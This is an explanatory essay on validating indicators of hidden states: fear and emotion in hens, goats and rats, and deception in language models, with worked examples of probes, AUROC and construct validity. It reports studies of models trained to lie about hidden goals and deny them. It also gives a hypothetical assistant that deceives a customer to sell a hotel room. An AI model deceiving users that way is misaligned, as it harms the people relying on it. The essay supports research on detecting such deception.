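# Validating Indicators of Hidden Internal States in Animals and Language Models

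## Hidden states and the indicators used to infer them

Animal welfare science studies how animals fare in human care, especially how they feel. Interpretability research studies the internal workings of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both fields study hidden states, like a hen's fear or a model's intent to deceive, that researchers cannot measure directly. Researchers must infer these states from indicators, which are things they can measure, such as a hormone level, a posture or a pattern of numbers inside a neural network. How reliable the inference is depends on how strong the evidence is that the indicator tracks the state.

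Researchers who study fear in laying hens may record heart rate or corticosterone (a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress and in other active states), or they may watch what the bird does. Campbell, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Housing System on Anxiety, Chronic Stress, Fear, and Immune Function*, compared hens in small wire cages with hens in floor pens that had perches, hay and wood shavings. To test tonic immobility, the death-feigning freeze of a captured bird, a researcher held a hen on its back for 15 seconds, stepped away and timed how long it lay still. Caged hens lay still for 136 seconds on average and penned hens for 83, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The caged hens also had more corticosterone in their feathers. Both results suggest that the caged hens were worse off, but another test gave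 the opposite result. The researchers played hens a recorded alarm call and timed how soon they began to eat, on the theory that an anxious bird stays watchful for longer. The caged hens began sooner, so by this measure they were less anxious than the penned hens.

A language model's denial can be just as hard to interpret. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to act on the belief that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model chose feminine word forms when a user asked for a French translation, but said it had no such information when asked outright. The translation showed that the denial was false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, removed that kind of clue by asking two models about the same hidden goal, which training had given to only one of them. Both denied having it, so one was lying and the other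 was honest. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the two denials had to be told apart by the models' activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing text. A classifier using these activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The researchers could calculate these percentages because they knew which goal each model had, which nobody knows about a model straight from its developer.

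### The missing reference

Many sciences rely on indicators. A mercury thermometer, for example, indicates temperature by the length of a column of mercury. Anyone who doubts the thermometer can test it in melting ice or compare it with an electronic sensor that works on a different principle. The philosopher Heather Browning distinguishes targets that could be measured directly with enough time and money from targets that cannot. An ecologist who uses a few species as an indicator of biodiversity could count the others, but researchers have no equivalent way to measure an animal's feelings. Browning (2023) explains in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* that they can collect data on how indicators vary with one another, but not on how any indicator varies with the feeling. They lack ground truth, which is the correct label for a case, known independently of the indicator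 under test. They therefore have to start from an assumption about what causes what.

Browning sorts indicators by their place in that causal chain. A causal indicator is a measurable cause of the hidden state, and an effect indicator is a measurable result of it. Withholding food from a goat is a causal indicator of distress, and the goat's call is an effect indicator. *Tonic immobility in spent hens after catching and transport* (1990) reports that hens transported to a processing plant lay still for longer than hens that workers had only caught and taken out of their cages. Transport is the presumed cause of fear, immobility is its presumed effect, and the fear itself is inferred. For a language model, an instruction to lie is a causal indicator of an intent to deceive, while a later confession or a pattern in the activations is an effect indicator.

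A causal indicator misleads when the cause is present but doesn't produce the state. For example, a hen may not mind the journey, and a model may treat the instruction as a game. An effect indicator misleads when something other than the state produces the effect.

### Valence, arousal and validity

Feelings differ in valence, which is how good or bad they are, and in arousal, which is how activated the body is. Terror and excited play are both high in arousal and have opposite valence, so an indicator that follows arousal alone cannot tell them apart. Campbell and colleagues point to immunoglobulin A, an antibody in saliva and the gut, as a possible marker of valence. Mice that exercised voluntarily for three weeks had more of it in their saliva, whereas prolonged forced exercise lowered it in horses, rats and humans. All of these animals exerted themselves, and what differed was whether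 they had chosen to. (The comparison also mixes species, which weakens it.)

Reliability is the consistency of a measure when it is repeated or when different people use it. In the alarm-call test, two observers timed when 12 of the hens began to eat, and their times agreed well (Cronbach's alpha, a statistic of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.84). Whether a late start means anxiety is a question of validity, which the observers' agreement does not answer. Classifiers that read activations are an extreme case, since they always give the same score for the same activations, whether or not the score is correct.

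The animal welfare scientist Georgia Mason uses the term construct validity for how accurately a measure reflects its intended concept. Researchers can assess it by checking for convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same state agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure does not respond to other states. An indicator can also fail to detect the state it is meant to track. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, gives the example of weight loss as a sign of suffering. An animal with a sudden illness may be close to death before it loses any weight, and fluid in the abdomen can hide the loss.

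In the hen experiment, the immobility and corticosterone results were consistent with each other, which is weak convergent evidence. The early feeding is harder to interpret. Fear is a reaction to a present threat and anxiety is a longer-lasting state, so caged hens might have more of one and less of the other. Or the caged hens, which did not get the cabbage that hung in the pens, may have been keener on the mealworms in the test arena. In that case the test responded to appetite and lacked discriminant validity. The researchers also scored how watchful each hen looked after the call, which might have distinguished between these explanations, but the scores did not differ between the groups.

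### How welfare science came to the problem

Puzzles like this one are about as old as the field. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964), a book on intensive farming, led the British government to commission scientists to work out what captive animals need. Marian Dawkins's *Animal Suffering: The Science of Animal Welfare* (1980) addressed suffering itself. Mason still quotes its advice to know the limits of your materials before you start to build.

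Some of those limits were plain by the early 1990s. In *Assessing animal welfare*, Sandøe and Simonsen (1992) described a dilemma for researchers. They could keep to what was considered real science and leave the public's questions about welfare without a satisfactory answer, or they could answer those questions and be accused of going beyond their evidence.

Mason and Mendl (1993), in *Why is there no simple way of measuring animal welfare?*, explained why the evidence often seemed contradictory. Researchers broadly agreed on which changes in body and behavior can indicate poor welfare. But each measure responds differently to a stressor, depending on the stressor's type, timing and duration, whether the animal feels in control, and how soon afterwards researchers take the measurement. Responses also vary between species, between individuals, and within one individual over time, and some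 also follow neutral or pleasant events. Two measures of the same animal can therefore give conflicting results even when both were taken correctly. Mason and Mendl suggested looking at consequences, such as whether an animal with a weakened immune system actually falls ill, and letting animals show by their choices which environments they prefer or avoid. They still expected the final interpretation to involve subjective judgment.

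Since then, much of the field has shifted its focus further toward feelings. Mason now defines a laboratory animal's welfare as its past and present affective states, from momentary fear to moods lasting weeks to the cumulative experience of a lifetime. Newer methods also try to detect these states. For instance, a low mood can make people expect the worst, and a judgment bias test looks for a similar effect in animals by checking whether they treat an ambiguous cue as a sign of reward or punishment. Mason also sets out five tests that an indicator should pass, but holds that no test will make it possible to measure an animal's experience rather than infer it.

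### How a probe works

For language models, one widely studied effect indicator is the probe, a classifier that researchers train to read a property such as lying from a model's activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) build a linear probe, the simplest kind, from about 200 short statements of fact. They present a statement as the model's own words, after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and record the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the network's computation. They leave out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that a sentence about the blue whale breaks off before the word that would make it true or false. They label the activations honest or deceptive according to the instruction.

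Next they fit a weighted sum. Write h for the list of activations, which is thousands of numbers long. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with an offset b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting means adjusting the weights w and the offset b until these probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. For example, a model might have two activations instead of thousands, with h = (2, 1). If the weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and the offset is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82.

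Researchers label a response deceptive when the probe's probability is above a threshold. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, average the activations over a whole response and use a threshold of 0.5. Cooney and colleagues instead run the probe on ordinary answers to everyday requests and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. To score new text, researchers record the activations at the same layer and apply the same weights and threshold.

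Suppose a probe gives four lies the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Lies caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
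|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5, or 20% | (75% + 80%) / 2 = 0.775 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5, or 0% | (25% + 100%) / 2 = 0.625 |

Balanced accuracy prevents a detector from scoring well just because lies are rare. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the lie has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers above lies. A probe with a decent AUROC can still give useless verdicts. On models trained to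 lie, one probe that Cooney and colleagues tested had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. It often scored lies above honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place to catch them.

### What the labels pass on

All of these figures measure agreement with the labels, and the labels affect every step. A wrong label in the training data shifts the probe's weights toward the mistake. If the ordinary answers used to set the threshold include a few lies, the threshold can end up too high. Both errors affect how the probe classifies new text, and a wrong label in the test data causes a correct classification to be counted as an error.

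Scattered labeling errors may do little damage. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels on their 163,016 training transcripts are wrong, but this estimate comes from another language model's judgment of the transcripts, and that judgment is itself an indicator.

Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones, because the probe reproduces them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the example of a truth probe trained only on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so training a probe for "the answer the task calls for" would use the same labels and produce the same probe. When the task calls for a lie, the two sets of labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer always add up to one. An AUROC of 0.3 for truth means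 0.7 for the prescribed answer. More training data of the same kind would not show which of the two properties the probe had picked up.

Natarajan and colleagues' labels record which instruction the model received. The instruction is a causal indicator of an intent to deceive, but a model told to pretend may only be playing a role. Probe performance also depends heavily on the exact wording of the instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%.

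### Error, knowing falsehood and strategic deception

Suppose a language model working as a travel assistant tells a customer that the last train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. The statement is an error if the model has the time wrong, and a knowing falsehood if the model believes the train leaves at eight, whatever its purpose in saying nine. Strategic deception is an attempt to reach a goal by causing a false belief, as when the model says nine so that the customer will miss the train and book a hotel.

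Researchers can label the statement false by checking a timetable. To label it a knowing falsehood, they need evidence of what the model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds. The conversation may contain the fact, for instance because the model has just looked up the timetable. The model may give the true answer once researchers remove whatever was pressing it to give another. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. Each kind of evidence rests on an assumption that is often safe but can fail, for example if the model overlooks a line in the timetable. The definition also has the odd consequence that a true statement can count as a knowing falsehood, if the model was trying to lie but was mistaken about the time.

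Labeling a response as strategic deception also requires knowing the model's goal, and researchers usually lack enough evidence of it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the confidently labeled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception. They explain part of the problem by comparing language models with animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. An animal's desires are usually fairly clear (food, safety, a mate), so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. A language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are its words, which are what the researcher is trying to check.

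## Why agreement between fallible indicators counts as evidence

Psychologists faced a similar shortage of labels in the 1950s. They had tests meant to measure anxiety or rigidity, but no agreed list of anxious or rigid people to try them on. They usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome they accepted as the standard for judging the test, such as later success in a job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what to do when no criterion is good enough. Finding a better criterion doesn't solve the problem, because that criterion needs checking too.

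One of their examples of a doubtful criterion is a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist finds a patient easygoing, then sees the patient straighten a crooked desk blotter, and on balance rates the patient rigid. A test based on whether patients count the dots in a drawing might give a different result. But counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the rating shouldn't automatically be trusted over the test.

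They proposed judging a test by a whole pattern of predictions. Suppose that students who score high on a questionnaire also tend to have sweaty palms after hearing that they failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0.50). The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Other correlations help to decide between the two. High scorers also strike their fraternity brothers as tense (0.45), think less clearly after painful electric shocks (0.55) and score high on an existing anxiety scale (0.68). The near-zero correlations of their scores with social class and career aims are as informative as the high ones, because they would be odd if the questionnaire measured ambition.

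Cronbach and Meehl called the theory behind such predictions a nomological network, a set of laws that connect a hidden attribute to observable things and to other hidden attributes. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be wrong. In the case of the caged hens that fed so soon after an alarm call, the theory that cages make hens anxious may be wrong.

A test can also support one inference and fail to support another. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Evidence that a probe reliably flags lies told on instruction does not show that it reliably flags lies a model tells unprompted. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

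### Agreement that comes from the method

Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63. Intelligence and voice are unlikely to be that closely related, so raters who thought well of a teacher probably gave that teacher higher ratings on everything. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed detecting such shared flaws by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlating every score with every other.

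An invented example shows how it works. An observer and a motion sensor each score a flock of hens for fear and for hunger. Each score has three parts:

score = 0.7 × state + 0.5 × method + noise

The method part is whatever an observer or a sensor adds to all its scores for a given hen. For example, an observer might score scruffy hens high on everything. Suppose the states and method effects are all unrelated, and that they and the scores each have a variance of 1. Two scores for the same state by different methods share only the state, so they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Two scores for different states by the same method share only the method effect, so they correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Repeated scores for the same state by the same method share both, so they correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, shown in brackets.

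| | Fear, observer | Hunger, observer | Fear, sensor | Hunger, sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, observer | (0.74) | | | |
| Hunger, observer | 0.25 | (0.74) | | |
| Fear, sensor | 0.49 | 0 | (0.74) | |
| Hunger, sensor | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | (0.74) |

The two fear scores converge, with a correlation of 0.49. They also discriminate, since each correlates more strongly with the other than with either hunger score. The observer's fear and hunger scores correlate at 0.25 because of the method alone, since fear and hunger are unrelated in this flock. A researcher who had only the observer's scores could easily conclude that fear and hunger are related in hens.

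Using the same method also inflates the agreement between repeated measurements. This is why Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible. The two lie on one continuum, so a second measurement that barely differs from the first provides little evidence of validity.

With the weights swapped, the fear scores correlate at only 0.25, while the observer's fear and hunger scores correlate at 0.49. Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed looked more like this. One set came from a 1937 study of rats, which measured hunger and thirst both in a running wheel and in an obstruction box, where something stands between the rat and its goal. Hunger in the wheel correlated with hunger in the box at 0.48, higher than the correlations between hunger in one apparatus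 and thirst in the other (0.35 and 0.31), which is modest evidence of validity. The evidence for thirst was weaker, with a correlation of 0.33 across the two apparatuses. Within the wheel, however, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92), so the wheel seems mostly to have recorded how much a given rat runs.

Campbell and Fiske accepted two clearly distinct methods as the minimum for convergence. No set number of comparisons is enough for discrimination, because showing that a measure of fear overlaps little with hunger and thirst doesn't rule out overlap with a state the researchers didn't test.

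### From an assumption to a tested indicator

The students could at least describe their own anxiety. For states that nobody can report, Browning sets out a procedure in four steps.

Researchers begin by assuming a link between the hidden state and one indicator, and the link should be plausible on other grounds. Goats are social animals that signal distress to one another, so it is reasonable to start with their calls as an indicator of distress. A less careful assumption can mislead researchers. The European Union's directive on laboratory animals, which sorts procedures by severity, treats conventional cages as neutral, although Mason points to evidence that they cause cumulative stress. Researchers who used caged animals as the unstressed comparison group would start from the wrong baseline.

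Next, researchers test an indicator of the other causal type. If they have assumed that hunger distresses goats, they withhold food and see whether the calls change. If they already trust an effect indicator, such as heart rate, they can use it to test a cause. They might have people handle some sheep and a machine handle others, then compare heart rates to see whether the type of handling matters. In both designs they manipulate the cause and measure the effect, but which link they assume and which they test differs.

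Researchers need an effect indicator to validate a causal indicator, because two causes of the same state need not occur together. Hunger and isolation may both distress goats, but a hungry goat is no more likely to be alone. The lack of a correlation between the two is therefore no evidence against either indicator, and a correlation wouldn't support them, since it might only mean that the same farmer underfeeds goats and isolates them. Recording the cause precisely doesn't help either. Cronbach and Meehl note that hours since feeding is not the same as hunger, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. To learn whether isolation distresses goats, researchers have to isolate some and observe the effects.

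Anything that changes a state should change all of its effects, so if an animal's heart rate and calling are both effects of the same state, each can serve as a check on the other. But this check requires a way to change the state, and at first we can only assume that a given method does so.

Browning's third step is to repeat the test from a different starting assumption. If a goat's calls change both when it cannot reach food and when it has no companions, the result no longer depends on the assumption about food alone. Browning thinks welfare research often skips this step. Scientists expose animals to something presumably stressful, record what changes, and from then on use those changes as signs of stress.

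Two different assumptions can share a weakness. Being kept from food and being kept from companions presumably both feel bad to a goat, but both are also likely to agitate it, so an indicator that responds to both may be tracking arousal rather than welfare. Browning argues that welfare is the most likely common factor between food and company, but that holds only if researchers also include a condition that is exciting and pleasant.

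In the last step, the validated indicator replaces the starting assumption and helps to test other indicators. This saves work but carries a risk, discussed below.

### Five tests and what each assumes

Mason collects five ways to validate an indicator of negative feelings. Each rests on a different assumption, so an indicator deserves more confidence if it passes more of these tests.

| Test | Assumption | Example |
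|---|---|---|
| Human self-report: look for measurable signs in people who report the state | Humans and the other species share the relevant biology | Drooling, groaning and high blood levels of a signaling molecule, substance P, as signs of nausea in dogs |
| Aversive conditions: expose animals to things they avoid when they can | Avoidance reflects a bad feeling | Zebrafish freeze and keep to the walls more in tanks of a kind they dislike |
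| Threats to fitness: expose animals to conditions that would have endangered their ancestors' survival or reproduction | Animals evolved to feel bad in such conditions, and still do | Mice that lose their mother too early mouth the cage bars more |
| Drugs: give animals drugs that alter feelings | The drugs affect feelings as researchers think they do | Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the time animals spend in the enclosed arms of a raised maze |
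| Already validated indicators: see whether a new sign varies with old ones | The old indicators are valid | Scores for pained facial expressions rise with tooth-grinding, lameness and hunched postures |

The assumptions behind these tests can fail in different ways. An odorless gas may kill an animal that feels no distress, and a drug may change how an animal moves through a maze by making it sleepy. But some tests share assumptions. Browning describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp to give animals drugs that people say make them happier or sadder. Like the dog-nausea test, this test depends on human self-report and on biology shared between species, so an indicator that passed both would have weaker support than if the tests relied on separate assumptions.

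Much of this table doesn't help with language models, because they have no nervous system in common with people and no ancestors in the wild. Researchers must base their starting assumptions on what they told or trained a model to do.

Even an indicator that passed all five tests would not establish how bad a state is, because it could rise steadily with suffering without showing where mild suffering ends and severe suffering begins. Mason suggests varying the dose in the drug test. If a low dose of a drug that relieves a bad feeling changes the indicator, the indicator probably reflects a mild state, whereas a sign of severe suffering might respond only to the highest doses. Laboratories do not yet have a gold standard for severity.

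### How much shared errors cost

Suppose that one hen in ten is afraid, and that researchers have three indicators of fear. Each indicator is positive for 80% of frightened hens and 20% of calm ones. In a flock of 1,000 hens, a single indicator is positive for 80 of the 100 frightened hens and 180 of the 900 calm ones. A hen that tests positive on it therefore has a 31% chance (80/260) of being afraid.

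Now suppose that all three fire. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of frightened hens and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of calm ones, which makes about 51 frightened hens and 7 calm ones. The chance that such a hen is afraid is 88%. If the errors are fully shared, the three indicators always fire together, and the chance stays at 31%. The general formula, with p for the share of hens that are afraid, is:

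P(afraid | all fire) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is the chance that all three indicators fire for a frightened hen, and b is the chance that all three fire for a calm one.

In this calculation, "independent" describes the indicators' mistakes. Among calm hens, a false alarm from one indicator must not make a false alarm from another more likely, and the same must hold for misses among frightened hens. The indicators should still agree across the whole flock, because fear drives all of them. Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined* that Bayesian philosophers, who treat evidence as a matter of probabilities, usually express the diversity of evidence in terms of this kind of independence.

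Real indicators are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the three fire or stay silent as one for a random 10% of hens, and err independently for the rest:

| Errors | All fire, frightened hen | All fire, calm hen | Chance that the hen is afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Shared for 10% of hens | 54.1% | 2.7% | 69% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 20% | 31% |

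A small overlap greatly weakens the evidence because it affects false alarms most. Three independent mistakes about the same calm hen are so rare that even occasional shared mistakes outnumber them. Adding indicators doesn't fix this. With ten indicators and the same 10% overlap, the probability that a hen is frightened when all of them fire is only about 50%, lower than with three. Ten independent indicators that each miss a fifth of frightened hens would seldom all fire even for a frightened hen, so complete agreement suggests that something other than fear triggered them.

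Such shared causes are easy to find. Excited play can raise heart rate, activity and glucocorticoids (hormones such as corticosterone) without any fear. Three probes trained on the same labeled statements would all learn any systematic error in those labels. Disagreement is also informative. If only two of the three independent indicators are positive, the chance of fear returns to 31%.

The calculation shows why independence matters, but researchers can't use it to turn real hormone readings into a probability, because nobody could measure the 80% and the 20% without already knowing which hens were afraid. Researchers can at least check whether different detectors make the same errors on language models they have trained to have a known goal.

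### Robustness and the charge of circularity

Philosophers call a result robust when several independent methods lead to it. The standard treatment of the idea, Wimsatt (1981), *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, begins with an image from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A chain of reasoning is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable can be strong even if each of its fibers is slender. An argument with ten steps, each 95% likely to be sound, has only a 60% chance of being sound throughout. If ten independent arguments support the same conclusion, one can fail and the others still support it.

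An obvious objection is that the procedure is circular. Researchers trust the goat's call because it responds to hunger, and they may then cite the call as evidence that hunger distresses goats. In the introduction to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) consider a pure case of this circularity. Three methods point to one result, and each of the four gains credibility from its fit with the others, although none had any at the start. They reply that real science looks more like a helix than a circle, because researchers use methods they already trust to establish new results, and use those results to establish newer methods. But each step still depends on an earlier one, and there is no first step to serve as a foundation.

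Thermometers went through the same process. NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describe the problem. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid, scientists need to know how height depends on temperature, but to find that out they would already need to know the temperature. Early thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water disagreed. Although all were marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, they read 50, 44 and 26 in the same conditions.

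In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested thermometer liquids by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and comparing each liquid's reading with the mixture's calculated temperature. Mercury came closest. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which John Dalton later disputed. Scientists would have needed a trustworthy thermometer to resolve that dispute.

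In work published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault used a test that needed far less theory and required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 354 °C and one made with crystal read 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to correct for the air in some thin tubes. He could do this because the tubes held so little air that errors there hardly mattered, and because he was testing whether the final readings agreed.

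The argument relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which holds that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If two thermometers give different readings in the same bath, they cannot both be right. Researchers can apply the principle to probes by training several on different samples of the same kind of text and comparing their scores on new text. Large disagreements would disqualify the method, but agreement would show only that the probes have learned the same thing, which may not be the state they were meant to detect.

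Regnault's test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer. According to the NYU notes, several types might each have been consistent but disagreed with one another, or no type might have passed. A thermometer filled with a different gas did read almost 3 degrees below an air thermometer at about 320 °C.

So scientists can improve a measure without a prior standard. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. Cronbach and Meehl had used the same history of thermometers. People first trusted mercury thermometers because they roughly matched how hot things felt. The thermometers then proved more consistent than touch. For example, they gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why they worked. By then,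 people trusted a thermometer over their own sense of touch when the two disagreed.

Welfare science is at an earlier stage than thermometry. Melting ice brings every thermometer to the same point, but no known situation puts every hen in exactly the same state. The field also has no counterpart to kinetic theory that would explain why a given posture or hormone level should go with a given feeling. In a passage that the NYU notes quote, Chang finds the real potential of this sort of mutual support in explaining progress rather than justification. By that standard, consistent results may show that researchers have a better indicator of fear than before, which is weaker than showing that the indicator measures fear.

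### What a picture of agreement leaves out

Soler and colleagues have further doubts about robustness, and two of them bear directly on welfare research. A diagram of several methods converging on one result shows only the methods that support it, and whoever draws it has already decided that the contrary evidence is unimportant. The hen experiment would look robust in a diagram that left out the feeding test.

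Their other doubt is about independence, which scientists seldom analyze explicitly. Two methods can be independent in content, sharing few assumptions, and still be connected through their history. If researchers kept adjusting a new fear score until it matched an old one, the two scores will keep agreeing, but that agreement adds little evidence.

Browning's last step, using a validated indicator to approve new ones, works against the step before it because it creates this kind of historical connection. Suppose an indicator gives the right answer about fear for 90% of hens. Researchers choose a second indicator because it matches the first for 90% of hens, and a third because it matches the second equally well. If the mismatches are independent, the second is right 82% of the time and the third 76%, although the researchers saw 90% agreement at every stage. A systematic error is worse,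 because if the original indicator tracks arousal rather than fear, each round of selection favors other measures of arousal, and agreement may even improve as the error spreads. Browning accepts that mistakes can grow in this way and recommends more than one independent test even when the starting indicator is validated.

A humane endpoint is a sign, such as a certain loss of weight, at which researchers must end an experiment or remove an animal from it to prevent severe suffering. To find such signs, scientists look back at animals whose clinical scores became bad enough to justify euthanasia and ask which earlier measurements predicted this. Mason points out that these studies assume the clinical scores are valid. If an animal can suffer badly before its score changes, a sign that predicts the score perfectly may still come too late. Mason suggests looking for evidence that doesn't depend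 on the scores, for example by asking patients with the same disease, and their doctors, which measurable signs come before severe suffering. Belief checks on language models can also be circular if researchers use a model's answers to establish what it believes and then judge the same answers against that belief.

### The limit set by other minds

However many tests succeed, a skeptic can still ask whether an animal feels anything. The skeptic can accept that the animal has an internal state that hunger and isolation bring on, that shows in its calls and heart rate, and that a drug relieves. These results are what one would expect if the animal has feelings, but they don't strictly rule out that it has none. Mason calls this the problem of other minds and says that validation will never fully solve it. The closest thing to an answer is the comparison with people, who can say what they feel.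 That comparison is less secure the less an animal's biology resembles ours, so it is stronger for a dog's nausea than for a zebrafish's anxiety.

Intent to deceive doesn't raise quite the same difficulty. The travel assistant that gives a customer the wrong train time in order to sell a hotel room is deceiving that customer whether or not it feels anything. Its belief and its goal are also hidden states, but they affect what the model does in other situations, such as when another customer asks about the same train and there is no hotel room to sell.

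## Experiments that change an animal's state

Researchers have to produce a good or bad state in an animal before they can find out what it looks like. Briefer, Tettamanti and McElligott (2015), in *Emotions in goats*, observed goats when they were undisturbed, waiting for food, frustrated over food, and alone. A later study of goat calls, *Goats distinguish between positive and negative emotion-linked vocalisations*, describes how researchers set up the last three situations. The goats stood in pairs in neighboring pens. Over three days of training, they learned to expect food when an experimenter came with a bucket, and on the fourth day the researchers recorded them as the bucket approached. The researchers frustrated a goat by feeding only its neighbor, and isolated one by leaving it alone in a pen for five minutes, after three days of getting it used to this.

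This design includes a condition that is both exciting and pleasant, in which goats wait for food. Judging by heart rate, waiting for food was highly arousing, as was the frustration of watching a neighbor eat, while isolation was less so. A measure that differs between the waiting and frustrated goats therefore probably reflects valence rather than arousal.

Most of the measures changed with arousal. More aroused goats breathed faster, and the intervals between their heartbeats varied less. They moved more, called more often and at a higher pitch, and pointed their ears forward. Three measures changed with valence. In the positive situation, the goats turned their ears back less often, held their tails up for longer, and made calls with a steadier pitch. Because ear position changed with both arousal and valence, an observer who scored only whether a goat's ears were moving would have confused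 the two.

The experiment could not test heart rate as a sign of arousal, because the researchers had used it to decide how aroused the goats were. It also included only one positive situation, so a raised tail might be a sign of a good mood or only of expecting a bucket. A later experiment by some of the same researchers gives more reason for caution. In *Investigation of reward quality-related behaviour as a tool to assess emotions*, Baciadonna, Briefer and McElligott (2020) again found more movement, faster heart rates and forward ears in the positive condition, but no differences in the sound of the calls. Their goats also kept their ears back for longer in the neutral condition than in the negative one, which is unexpected if backward ears are a sign of feeling bad.

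### The judgment bias test

The judgment bias test starts from the prediction that animals in a low mood will expect bad outcomes, as people in a low mood often do. Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004) tested this in rats in *Cognitive bias and affective state*. They trained rats to press a lever after one tone to get food, and not to press it after another tone to avoid a burst of white noise. They kept some of the rats in unpredictable housing, meant to lower their mood, and then played tones of intermediate pitch. The rats from unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever and tended to press it less often, as if they were less inclined to expect food after an ambiguous tone.

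Most later versions keep this structure. The animal learns a positive and a negative training cue, then encounters ambiguous cues between them, often one in the middle and one nearer to each training cue. Researchers usually give no reward or punishment after an ambiguous cue, so that the animal does not learn what outcome to expect from it. They score either the share of ambiguous cues that the animal treats like the positive one, or how quickly it responds.

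A measure of response speed has to account for trials in which the animal doesn't respond. In *A Screen-Peck Task for Investigating Cognitive Bias in Laying Hens*, Deakin, Browne and colleagues (2016) gave hens ten seconds to peck at a colored circle on a screen. Suppose a hen sees the same circle eight times, ignores it three times, and pecks after 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 seconds the other five times. Its score is its total waiting time divided by its number of pecks, or 55/5 = 11 seconds. The score can exceed the ten-second limit because the total includes the time from trials without a peck.

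Tasks in which the animal either responds or holds back are also weak because an animal that fails to restrain itself will look optimistic, and one that fails to react will look pessimistic (Adriaense, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2021, *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias*). Giving the animal two levers, one for each cue, avoids this problem, but training usually takes longer.

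A simple model of the decision shows what else can imitate pessimism. Let p be the probability, by the rat's estimate, that a tone means food. Let R be the value of the food to the rat and C the cost of the noise. The rat should press when

p × R > (1 − p) × C

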